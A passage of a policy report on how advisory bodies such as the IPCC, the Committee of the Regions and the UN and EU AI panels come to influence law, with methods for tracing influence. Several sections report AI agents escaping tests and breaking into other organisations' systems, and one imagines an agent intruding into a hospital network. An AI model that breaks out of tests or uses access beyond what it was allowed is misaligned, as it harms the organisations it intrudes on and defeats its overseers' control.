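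Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance also shaped the law. They made privacy a major public issue while the Parliament was working on its position, and strengthened the members who wanted strict rules. They explain the GDPR's strictness better than they explain the Board's powers, which legislators needed in any case to settle disputes. Hildén (2019) notes that many people regard the GDPR as one of the most lobbied laws in EU history, so the Working Party's opinions competed with a great deal of other advice.

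This history applies only partly to AI. The Working Party's members were regulators who already made binding decisions at home, so legislators only had to give them joint powers. The academics on the EU's Scientific Panel have no such powers. If one of the EU's advisory bodies on AI follows the same path, it will most likely be the AI Board, because its members represent the governments that enforce part of the AI Act.

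### The IPCC and two climate agreements

The UN Environment Programme and the World Meteorological Organization founded the IPCC in 1988. The General Assembly endorsed it that December and asked it to consider, among other things, what a future climate convention might contain. The IPCC published its first report in 1990. The Assembly opened treaty negotiations in December of that year, and governments adopted the UN climate convention in May 1992.

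That is quick for a new body, largely because governments had asked for the assessment before they negotiated, and many of them already wanted a treaty. Nobody has asked the UN's AI panel to prepare for a treaty, and the panel could not propose one under its mandate.

The IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5 °C of warming also began with a request. Small island states had pressed for a limit below 2 °C when governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, and the conference invited the IPCC to report on what difference a lower limit would make. The IPCC delivered the report on time, but at the climate conference in Katowice that December, four governments refused to "welcome" it and wanted only to "note" it. In diplomatic language, noting a report acknowledges that it exists, while welcoming it goes some way towards endorsing it. The final text welcomed the report's "timely completion" and invited countries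 to make use of it.

Some governments did more than the Katowice conference asked of them. A week after the report came out, the British government asked its official climate advisers whether it should tighten its 2050 target. The following May they recommended a target of net zero emissions, and Parliament made it law in June 2019, within nine months of the report. Street protests and the Paris Agreement also pushed Britain in that direction, so the report was one cause among several.

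After 38 years the IPCC has no power to bind anyone. Its influence has come from governments that chose to use its findings.

### The Committee of the Regions and the treaty calendar

The Committee of the Regions exists because regional governments, above all the German states, worried that European integration was taking over their work. The Commission supported them and had already set up an informal committee of local and regional representatives in 1988. According to Schönlau, other national governments were sceptical, and some wanted to put the regions into the existing Economic and Social Committee. The compromise was a separate committee without a vote, which first met in 1994.

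The European Committee of the Regions gained rights each time governments revised the EU treaties. The Amsterdam Treaty of 1997 was the first to widen the EU institutions' duty to consult it. The Lisbon Treaty, in force since December 2009, made "territorial cohesion", one of the committee's central ideas, a goal of the EU. It also let the committee go to the Court of Justice to defend its own rights and to challenge laws that break the principle of subsidiarity, under which the EU should act only where national, regional or local authorities cannot do the job well enough.

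The committee does not appear to have brought any case by 2024. The right to sue may still have an effect, because legislators who know that the committee could sue have a reason not to skip a required consultation. But a lawsuit over its prerogatives can only force them to ask for an opinion, not to read it. The committee has more power in subsidiarity cases, because the Court could annul a law, but a body that depends on good relations with the Commission and the Parliament will hesitate to sue them.

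The 15 years between the committee's first meeting and its right to sue reflect the treaty calendar as much as the committee's efforts. It could lobby in any year, but governments could grant such a right only when they reopened the treaties, and they have not carried out a general revision since Lisbon. At three successive revisions the committee also asked for the status of a full EU institution, and governments refused each time.

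### The Global Partnership on AI

In 2018 Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI modelled on the IPCC. The United States was reluctant and joined only in May 2020. The Global Partnership on AI started in June 2020 with 15 founding members, including the EU. The OECD hosted its secretariat, and centres in Montreal and Paris supported expert groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation.

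The partnership published reports and ran projects, but no member had to respond to them. The OECD, in the same building, had adopted its own AI principles in 2019 and had its own network of experts, so governments could already get advice on AI policy there. From 2023 the G7 and the AI safety summits took up much of the ministers' attention. In July 2024 the members merged the partnership with the OECD's work on AI and kept the partnership's name, with 44 countries taking part.

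No law or treaty is known to have changed because of the partnership's work as a separate body. Some of its projects may have helped national ministries in ways that nobody recorded. The merger may even increase the influence of its experts, who now work within an organisation that governments consult on many other subjects. But the partnership did not lead to the independent panel on AI that Canada and France had wanted.

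### Years to a first effect

| Body | Began work | First documented effect | Years | Formal power | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 29 Working Party | 1996 | Right to data protection in the EU Charter, 2000 | 4 | Binding decisions, through the Board that replaced it, 2018 | 22 |
| IPCC | 1988 | UN climate convention, 1992 | 4 | None | – |
| Committee of the Regions | 1994 | Wider consultation under the Amsterdam Treaty, 1997 | 3 | Right to sue, 2009 | 15 |
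| Global Partnership on AI | 2020 | None known | – | None before the 2024 merger | – |

An effect counts here if a later text contains something the body had supplied or asked for. In each case others wanted the same thing, so the dates show when it was adopted, but the body only probably influenced the substance of the text. The committee's entry is the weakest of the three because its first effect was on its own mandate, not on a policy.

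The UN's AI panel first met in March 2026. If it takes as long as the three older bodies did to have an effect, its first will come in 2029 or 2030, after the first members' terms have ended. But the General Assembly may decide whether the panel continues at the session that opens in September 2027, when the panel will be 18 months old. At that age the IPCC had not yet published its first report. Governments that expect the panel to have changed a law by then will almost certainly be disappointed, so its supporters would do well to agree early on a more modest test, such as how many ministries have used one of its findings.

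Formal powers took much longer, and in both cases legislators granted them while rewriting a founding text for wider reasons. An advisory body can prepare for such a rewrite but can rarely cause one.

The table also makes success look more common than it is. Scholars mostly write the histories of bodies that last, and governments have less reason to close a body that has had an early effect. Suppose governments create 20 advisory bodies, and 12 close within five years without changing anything. Of the eight that last, six have had some effect. Somebody who studied only those eight would find a success rate of 75 per cent, but the true rate is 30 per cent. The table includes the Global Partnership because it is recent and concerned AI, but it omits dozens of forgotten committees.

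However, a body can succeed even if it closes. The UN's temporary High-Level Advisory Body on AI proposed a panel and a dialogue, and governments had created both within a year of its final report. Governments were already negotiating similar proposals, so the body cannot take all the credit, but few permanent bodies have had their main recommendations adopted so soon.

### Governments that leave or stop paying

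An advisory body can lose in a day a relationship with a government that took decades to build. On 7 January 2026 Donald Trump ordered American agencies to leave 66 international organisations, 35 outside the UN and 31 within it, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026). The list in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) includes the IPCC, its counterpart for biodiversity, and the Venice Commission, which advises governments on constitutional law. It also includes the UN climate convention, a treaty the IPCC helped to bring about.

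The White House says that the organisations the United States is leaving no longer serve American interests. *Trump administration withdraws from dozens of international organisations in unprecedented move* (Farand, 2026) reports that the administration considers them wasteful and ineffective, and that commentators see the withdrawal as a blow to decades of international norm setting. Both views could be right about different organisations on the list, which ranges from the International Cotton Advisory Committee to the UN Population Fund.

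The American withdrawal from the IPCC immediately leaves a gap in the trust fund that pays for the panel's meetings. American scientists can still take part if universities or scientific societies with observer status nominate them, but the government will no longer help choose them or send delegates to argue over the summary for policymakers. The summary may be easier to approve with one fewer government able to object to a sentence, but those negotiations were the only point at which American officials had to say publicly which findings they disputed.

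The order does not mention the UN's AI panel or the OECD, but the review of other organisations continues under it. A government could not leave the panel in the same way, because its members are individuals rather than states. The panel's two American members still serve. Brookings reports that the United States also sent a White House science adviser to the Global Dialogue in Geneva, and that the adviser spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

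The panel can still lose support indirectly:

- It works "within existing resources" of the UN, and the United States is liable for 22 per cent of the UN's regular budget. If Washington pays late or not at all, the UN has less staff time to give the panel.
- UNESCO lends staff to the panel's secretariat. In July 2025 the United States announced that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026, which will reduce that agency's income.
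- The Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more, according to participants in a discussion that Brookings held in July 2026. If governments do not renew it, the panel will lose its main official audience in May 2027, with about 21 months of its members' terms still to run.

The last of these may be the most serious, because other donors can replace money but not a meeting that all governments are invited to attend.

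### Governments that deal elsewhere

A government can also keep taking part in an advisory body while making its decisions elsewhere. The Working Party met this problem when the Commission bypassed it in negotiations with Washington. The UN panel faces the same problem on a larger scale. According to panel figures cited by Brookings, the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 per cent. An agreement between the two would cover about 90 per cent of that capacity without the other 191 member states.

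When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. During Xi's visit to Washington in late September, they agreed to hold regular exchanges about risks and benefits, with a round in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) and the White House describe the terms in much the same way, except for the name. Xinhua uses "artificial intelligence", while the American version is the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) adds that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use the American term.

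The agreement left the main practical questions open. An investor quoted in the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the channel. Paul Triolo, an adviser on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling the other side, and probably appoint technical staff. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that without agencies that can evaluate models and define thresholds, the leaders' endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process". The two leaders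 met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit.

Both countries are also building their own groups. Brookings reports that 24 signatories have joined Pax Silica, an American initiative on chip and AI supply chains, and that 29 countries signed the agreement in July to create China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Participants in the Brookings discussion thought the Chinese organisation was more for show than for commitments, and noted that it had no Western members. They worried that the two initiatives would together lead governments to see AI governance as a choice between two camps.

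The UN panel can still be useful to two governments that negotiate in private. They need to agree on what the dangers are, and each has reason to distrust an account written by the other. A published assessment by scientists from many countries can give them a starting point without either having to accept the other's account. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends that the talks stick to shared technical risks, such as cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems, and leave out export controls. The scientific reports have the most to offer on these technical risks.

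Such use may already be happening in China. Participants in the Brookings discussion said that the categories of risk in the International AI Safety Report (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) appear in Chinese AI law and guide how the authorities track risks. This evidence is second-hand and anonymous, and Chinese officials may have drawn up similar categories themselves. But China nominated an expert to advise on the report, so its officials had ample opportunity to read it.

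A shared assessment could help most in the incident channel. Suppose an agent under test at an American company breaks into the network of a Chinese hospital. Chinese officials see an attack from American servers. American officials tell them through the channel that it was an accident, and the Chinese officials have to decide whether to believe them. The UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face breach describes how escaped agents behaved there. If both governments had already accepted such a description, the Chinese officials could compare it with the traces in the hospital's network. They could not be certain, because a skilled attacker might imitate the pattern, but they would have more evidence than the American denial alone.

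Regular reporting is another advantage. The last official American-Chinese dialogue on AI before this year's agreement took place in May 2024, under the previous American administration (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). More than two years then passed without another, while both the officials and the technology changed. A panel that reports every year can keep a common record through such a gap, so the next delegations do not have to begin by arguing about what happened in the meantime.

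The argument is weaker for the United States, which nominated nobody to advise on the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report and opposed the UN panel's membership. Its negotiators may not want to be seen using either the report or the panel's document. They could still use the definitions without naming the source. That would affect one of the most important negotiations about AI, but the panel would have great difficulty proving it.

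## Judging whether influence is real

An advisory body can shape a decision without any official admitting it, or take credit for a decision that officials would have made anyway. Overestimating influence is the easier mistake, because the body, its funders and sometimes the officials like to think the body made a difference. To avoid this mistake, researchers can compare texts in the order they were written and find out how officials got from one to the next, a method political scientists call process tracing.

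### Tracing a recommendation

The work has six steps:

1. Choose the recommendations before anyone knows the outcome, and only those specific enough to recognise later. A proposal that companies keep activity logs for two years leaves a recognisable mark. A call for trustworthy AI matches almost any later text.
2. Record how things stood on the day the advice arrived, including the latest draft, officials' speeches and other groups' submissions. Keep copies, because institutions often replace old drafts on their websites.
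3. Compare that record with the final text and list every change, including changes that go against the advice.
4. Follow the documents and people that could have carried the advice, such as letters, minutes, amendments and phone calls between a rapporteur and the official drafting the text. An odd number or an error that reappears is much better evidence than a shared general idea.
5. Write down the other possible causes and look for the traces each would have left. A ministry that had already planned the change will have papers from before the advice. If a scandal caused it, countries with the same scandal but no advisory body will probably have made a similar change.
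6. Give most weight to cases in which the deciding body first disagreed, preferably in writing.

Early disagreement matters because it makes other causes of a change less likely. Suppose officials would follow the advice with probability p, and other causes would produce the same change with probability q, regardless of the advice. If the change happens, the probability that it needed the advice is p(1 − q) / (p + (1 − p)q). The numerator is the chance that officials follow the advice and no other cause would have produced the change, and the denominator is the chance that the change happens for any reason.

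If advice has a 0.2 chance of persuading officials (p), the probability that a change depended on the advice varies with how likely they were to make it anyway (q). Officials with no firm view might have made the change anyway half the time, so q is 0.5 and the probability is 0.17. Officials who had argued against the change would seldom have made it unprompted. If q is 0.05 for them, the probability is 0.79. They are also harder to persuade, but even if p falls to 0.1, the probability is 0.66.

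Nobody can measure p or q for a real decision, so the formula is useful mainly as a warning that friendly offices provide weak evidence of influence even when they adopt every recommendation. It can also mislead, because negotiators sometimes open with a position they intend to give up, and advice then has little to do with their retreat.

### What remains of a high score

An advisory body might send legislators 40 recommendations on a draft law, find 30 of them in the final law, and announce an uptake of 75 per cent in its annual report. That figure would overstate the body's influence if texts written before it made its recommendations already contained some of the 30.

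| Recommendations counted | Number | In the final law | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| Only those not yet in the draft when the advice arrived | 24 | 14 | 58% |
| Only those that nobody else had already proposed in writing | 14 | 5 | 36% |
| The same 14, counting only changes that documents or interviews connect to the advice | 14 | 2 | 14% |

The legislators' own draft already contained 16 of the 30. Another nine had appeared in amendments or letters from governments and companies. Two of the remaining five have a paper trail or a witness.

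Two underestimates the body's influence, because the filters also remove some real effects. The body's support may have saved a clause that opponents wanted to delete, and a government that proposed the same amendment earlier may have got the idea at one of the body's seminars. The fair conclusion is that the advice caused at least two of the 14 changes and possibly all of them, and that it may have protected some of the other 16 points.

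Uptake is also easy to inflate. If the same body had added 20 recommendations endorsing undisputed clauses, it would have reported 50 out of 60, or 83 per cent, without telling legislators anything more.

### The auditors' comparison of 20 opinions

The European Court of Auditors tried a version of the first comparison on the EU's two consultative committees. It took ten opinions on mandatory referrals from each committee and used AI tools to compare the Commission's proposal, the committee's suggested amendments and the final law. It found possible matches for nine of the Economic and Social Committee's ten opinions and eight of the Committee of the Regions' ten. (Elsewhere the audit counts only four mandatory referrals in its sample for the Committee of the Regions, so it is unclear how it arrived at ten.)

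The auditors state that this comparison alone cannot establish a causal link. An opinion counted if even one small element of it matched something in the law. They did not check whether other groups had asked for the same change, or how often a trade association's position paper would have matched by the same test. They present the exercise as evidence that impact can be measured if the committees also follow each negotiation closely and ask the people involved.

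Their best example concerns protected product names, such as those of regional cheeses and wines. In July 2022 the Economic and Social Committee opposed a new definition of "evocation", the offence of bringing a protected name to mind without using it. It also opposed transferring several tasks to the EU's intellectual property office. The final law of April 2024 left out the definition and kept only one transfer, which the committee had not contested. The law therefore matched the committee's specific objections, but it was the Commission that had held the opposite view, while the Parliament and the Council made the decision. Producers' groups and members of the Parliament also objected to the office's role, so the legislators may not have needed persuading.

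The example from the Committee of the Regions is weaker. The committee commented on the EU Cyber Solidarity Act in November 2023. The final preamble mentions vulnerabilities at local and regional level, but a preamble creates no obligations. The committee also made a more specific request for a clear reference to regional and local authorities, whether or not national law treats them as highly critical, but that request failed.

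The audit is less careful about opinions that the committees wrote on their own initiative. It describes the Economic and Social Committee's 2023 call for an EU "Blue Deal" on water as creating momentum that led to the appointment of a commissioner responsible for water. The committee had actively promoted the idea, and 36 members of the Parliament had signed a joint letter with it, so there is at least a visible route by which it could have influenced the decision. For housing, the audit traces the Commission's December 2025 plan to a 2020 opinion from the Economic and Social Committee in one case, and to opinions that the Committee of the Regions had adopted since 2017 in another. Both may have helped. But if each committee counted the plan as its own success, one decision would be counted twice, and neither count would allow for other possible causes, such as rising rents and the Socialists'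 campaign for a housing commissioner. The audit also credits the Committee of the Regions with prompting a new strategy for the EU's outermost regions, although the Commission had already been revising its strategy every few years since 2004.

Using late opinions as a control would have improved the comparison. Of the Economic and Social Committee's 281 opinions with a known date for the vote, 44 arrived after the parliamentary committee had voted. Those opinions had little chance of changing the law, so any matches among them mostly reflect views that legislators already shared. Suppose 85 per cent of the 237 timely opinions matched the final law, and 75 per cent of the late ones did. The ten-point difference would suggest that timely advice had an effect in about 24 cases, far fewer than the 201 matches. The test is imperfect because legislators may know a committee's views before the formal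 vote, and late opinions may concern different kinds of law. It would still have taken little work, since the auditors already had the dates.

The auditors' main criticism is that the committees measure their output and visibility, such as opinions, meetings and media mentions, but don't systematically track what happens to their recommendations. The Committee of the Regions publishes an annual impact report that mostly describes activity. The Economic and Social Committee has published one collection of "success stories", which covers 11 opinions. The committee adopted 1,015 opinions between 2019 and 2024, and readers cannot tell from a collection chosen after the event how often the others failed.

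The auditors want both committees to use outcome indicators by December 2027, and suggest the number of opinions reflected in legislation as one. That would be better than counting press mentions, but it is the same kind of measure as the 75 per cent figure in the invented example. A better indicator would report how many recommendations proposed changing the existing draft, how many of those changes were made, and in how many cases an official confirmed the connection. Newer formats make this easier because a clerk can compare the proposed amendments line by line with the legislation. The Committee of the Regions has written amendments in legislative style since 2015, and the Economic and Social Committee began a pilot in 2024 that uses the Parliament's own format.

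Even a careful comparison of texts may not reveal all of an advisory body's influence. *Influencing Decision Making* (2024), a thesis on the Committee of the Regions' non-mandatory opinions, compared legislative proposals, the opinions, the institutions' reactions and the adopted laws. It found some influence, but words or phrases that came directly from an opinion were sometimes hard to identify. Legislators rewrite what they borrow, so the procedure also needs interviews.

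### Seven recommendations to the United Nations

The UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI appears to have done very well. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, made seven recommendations in September 2024, and something resembling most of them now exists. The table places each recommendation on the five-step scale from delivered advice to a changed outcome.

| Recommendation | What followed | Earlier origins or other causes | Step the evidence supports |
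|---|---|---|---|
| International scientific panel | The UN panel, August 2025 | Canada and France proposed one in 2018; drafts of the Global Digital Compact included one from April 2024 | 4 |
| Policy dialogue twice a year | The Global Dialogue, once a year | Drafts of the Compact included an annual dialogue from April 2024 | 4 |
| AI standards exchange | An AI Standards Exchange Database, launched by the ITU and its partners in 2025 | Britain's AI Standards Hub, 2022 | 4 |
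| Capacity development network | Promises of partnerships on AI skills in the Compact | An Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building, July 2024 | 4, for the general aim only |
| Global fund for AI | A request in the Compact for financing options, then plans for consultations | Developing countries' long-standing requests for finance | 3 |
| Global AI data framework | A UN working group on data governance in general | Separate talks on data in the Compact | 1 |
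| AI office in the UN Secretariat | The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, January 2025 | The technology envoy's office, since 2021 | 4, in part |

Five of the seven have some uptake, or 71 per cent. Other people had already proposed or begun four of those five in some form, which leaves the standards exchange, where the distinctive name is a good sign. (Britain's hub had offered a similar service nationally.)

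The final report came out on 19 September 2024, only three days before governments adopted the Compact after months of negotiation. But the negotiators must have known about the body's proposal for a fund before then, because the Compact refers to it. The body had also issued an interim report in December 2023, four months before the first draft of the Compact. That report described functions that an institution should perform, including regular expert assessment modelled on the IPCC, but did not settle which institution. The body could therefore have influenced the first draft. However, the technology envoy's office supported both the body and the negotiations, so ideas could have passed in either direction, and only internal papers would show which.

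Details are better evidence of influence than headline proposals. The body wanted the dialogue to meet twice a year, but governments kept the annual meeting from their own drafts. It also wanted the panel to publish quarterly research digests, which the panel's mandate does not require. However, it proposed occasional reports on emerging issues too, and these were absent from the Compact but appeared in the elements paper of February 2025 in the form of briefs. That order of events is consistent with influence. The most obvious other source for the idea is the IPCC, which has published special reports for decades. A researcher could also check how many others asked for briefs in the written submissions the United Nations took from organisations between 1 and 21 February 2025, ending a week before the elements paper.

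Personal links are also worth checking. Carme Artigas, who co-chaired the advisory body, had been Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, and Spain's ambassador later helped lead the talks on the panel's mandate. An interview could establish whether the report shaped Spain's drafts. The advisory body's secretariat was part of the technology envoy's office, which stood to grow if the recommendation for an AI office succeeded. The UN might well have expanded the envoy's office without any advice.

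The fund is the clearest case of a recommendation that drew a response but no result. In the Compact, governments asked the Secretary-General for voluntary financing options that took account of the proposal. In September 2025 Guterres announced plans for consultations on a Global Fund for AI Capacity Development, according to *News, Publications and Consultations from the Past Week*, a bulletin from eco, the German internet industry association. The fund is the only recommendation that a government text attributes to the body, yet by then it had made less progress than several whose origin is doubtful.

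Most of the body's recommendations were therefore taken up, and it can plausibly claim to have changed the outcome on briefs and standards. It has no proven case at step five. As for the panel itself, the body may have made an idea already in the drafts look more respectable, a kind of influence that comparing texts cannot detect.

### The panel's report and the Geneva summary

The UN panel's first report offers a shorter test of influence, because the Global Dialogue's co-chairs wrote their summary after the panel had presented the report. All four areas of "emerging convergence" that the UN Innovation Network reproduces have counterparts in the report, but they also have counterparts in earlier texts.

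| Area of convergence in the summary | Similar point in the panel's report | Where it appeared earlier |
|---|---|---|
| AI's promise and its wide implications | Opportunities in science, health, education and agriculture | A thematic discussion in the Dialogue's programme |
| Divides in infrastructure, computing power and skills | Benefits will be unequal without investment | The Dialogue's founding aims; a 2025 summary from another Geneva meeting |
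| Human rights and the protection of children | Sections on human rights and on child safety | A thematic discussion on human rights |
| Nobody can govern AI alone | The need for international cooperation | The Dialogue's founding aims |

The second row looks the most promising for the panel, but governments would very likely have concluded in 2026 that sharing AI's benefits fairly takes investment and cooperation, even if the panel had never met. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* reports the panel's warning that countries will not share those benefits fairly unless governments invest in infrastructure, people and cooperation. The co-chairs likewise called for sustained investment and cooperation. However, closing digital divides was already one of the Dialogue's purposes, as Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural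 meeting* notes, and those purposes date from 2025. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) contains another co-chairs' summary, from an AI governance meeting in Geneva in July 2025, and offers it as an input to the UN Dialogue. The report also mentions a "huge hunger" for governance that includes access to skills and infrastructure.

The panel's report and the co-chairs' summary probably resemble each other largely because both started from the subjects governments had listed in 2025. The wording of the summary also supports this. Its list of implications, "social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical", closely follows the title of a session in the programme the United Nations published, and its phrase "inclusive and interoperable approaches" comes from the title of the ministers' session.

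The central warning on the website of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. The panel adds that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. The most informative comparison is with the four areas of convergence, which include neither point, although safe and trustworthy AI had its own thematic discussion. Delegates could have raised the warning in the debate, which the full summary also records, but the co-chairs did not find enough agreement to list it. They may have thought that governments disagreed about risk, or they may have preferred to avoid a subject on which the United States and many developing countries had other priorities.

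Step one is certain, because the panel presented its report in plenary. Step two is likely for some governments but unproven. The matches in the table count as uptake only under a loose definition, because none of the shared points was new. The co-chairs wrote that countries must build "capacity, not access alone", and CADE also reports this as a theme of the summary. To credit the panel with this phrase, one would have to find it in the panel's report and show that ministers had not already been using it in their speeches.

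July's summary is now a useful baseline for 2027 because its four areas contain no statement that safeguards are falling behind. If the "common understandings" of May 2027 include one, governments will have moved towards the panel's main finding after first leaving it out. That would be better evidence of the panel's influence than another paragraph on digital divides. However, the Hugging Face breach will be a strong rival explanation, because it became public between the two meetings and any government could have drawn the same lesson from news coverage.

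### The EU panel's first six months

The EU's Scientific Panel advises an office that makes decisions, so the panel's effects should be easier to find. The table starts with the panel's appointment, which *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement* reported in The Brussels Times.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 June | The Commission appoints the panel |
| July | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose that their models broke out of tests and into other organisations' systems |
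| 2 August | The Commission gains enforcement powers over general-purpose models |
| Late August | The AI Office sends information requests to more than 30 companies |
| 9 October | The panel holds a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents |
| 6 November | The AI Office sends OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents |
| 24 November | The Commission has the companies' replies |
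| 4 December | Bloomberg reports plans for formal investigations |

The August requests are the easiest to judge. The panel had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, and there were plenty of other causes. Foo (2026) reported for Reuters that on 31 July officials told reporters that both companies had informed the Commission of the incidents before making them public, and that the Commission would consider whether to follow up. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that researchers and campaign groups had written to the Commission's leaders to urge early use of the new powers. Most of the recipients had failed to publish summaries of their training data, which is unrelated to escaped agents.

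One report, Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, does credit the panel. It describes the October meeting and then says that the AI Office, following the experts' advice, sent requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models. But Mondaq lists the same three subjects in the requests of late August. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported requests on 26 August, three days before the date Mondaq gives. On either date, the requests came six weeks before the meeting. The panel could have given advice in July, but nobody has reported that it did, so the evidence for the August requests does not reach even step one.

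The November questions are a much better case. In Lisbon Virkkunen told journalists that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions the previous Friday, including how many incidents had happened and which had occurred in Europe (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). These correspond to the questions that the Commission says the panel contributed. The meeting came four weeks earlier, the subject matches and the Commission acknowledges the source, so the case reaches step four. (Bloomberg's sources put the Commission's approach to the two companies in October, which would still be after the meeting if it fell in the second half of the month.)

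Step five is harder. Virkkunen's own reason for the questions was that the companies' incident reports did not provide a complete picture and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying Euronews, reports that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The AI Office also has an AI safety team of 38 people, by the Commission's count in Soares's article, who could have written such questions. Without the panel, the office would almost certainly still have asked the companies something. The panel may have changed which questions it asked, and outside specialists might have added the one about what the companies had altered since the incidents. A draft of the questions from before 9 October would quickly settle the matter.

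Tracing people is difficult in this case. The AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser is Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, and the European Commission lists an Alessandro Abate from Italy among the panel's 60 members. If they are the same person, as seems very likely, advice could reach the AI Office without a letter or a meeting. That may improve the questions, but it makes it harder to tell which ideas came from the panel and which from the office's own staff.

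The Commission may also have used the panel symbolically, since it publicised the panel's contribution itself. According to Punto Informatico, Virkkunen convened the October meeting and used her speech there to list incidents involving OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators. Still, the meeting took place before the AI Office wrote its specific questions, and an office that only wanted political cover could have waited until the companies complained.

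The planned investigations have no known connection to the panel. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that people familiar with the matter expect proceedings as early as December, or possibly in January. The Commission's spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The companies' answers, which arrived on 24 November according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, are a more direct cause of the investigations than any advice. The hardest question, whether the AI Act applies to incidents during testing, is also a legal one. A Commission official told reporters that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Scientists can explain how an agent escaped, but they have no special authority on what counts as placing a model on the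 market.

There is no public record of the panel using its formal instruments. The Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November, lists no qualified alert or opinion, though the panel may have sent an alert in confidence. The page lists the October meeting's subjects as loss of control, how well people can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. The panel has had good access. Its chair and vice-chair appeared with the head of the AI Board at the Advisory Forum's meeting on 16 November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Such access is formal influence, and its value depends on what the AI Office does afterwards.

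Disagreements are the most informative cases for judging influence, but none between the panel and the AI Office is on record yet. Both wanted the same answers from OpenAI and Anthropic. An investigation could produce a disagreement, for example if the panel's experts thought a model too dangerous to stay on the market and the officials preferred to accept promises from the company. The panel can prepare by keeping a dated file of each piece of advice, the AI Office's draft at the time and the text the Office finally adopted. Confidentiality would keep most of that file closed for now, but a later auditor could consult it instead of relying on the memories of people who by then had reason to exaggerate or play down the panel's influence.
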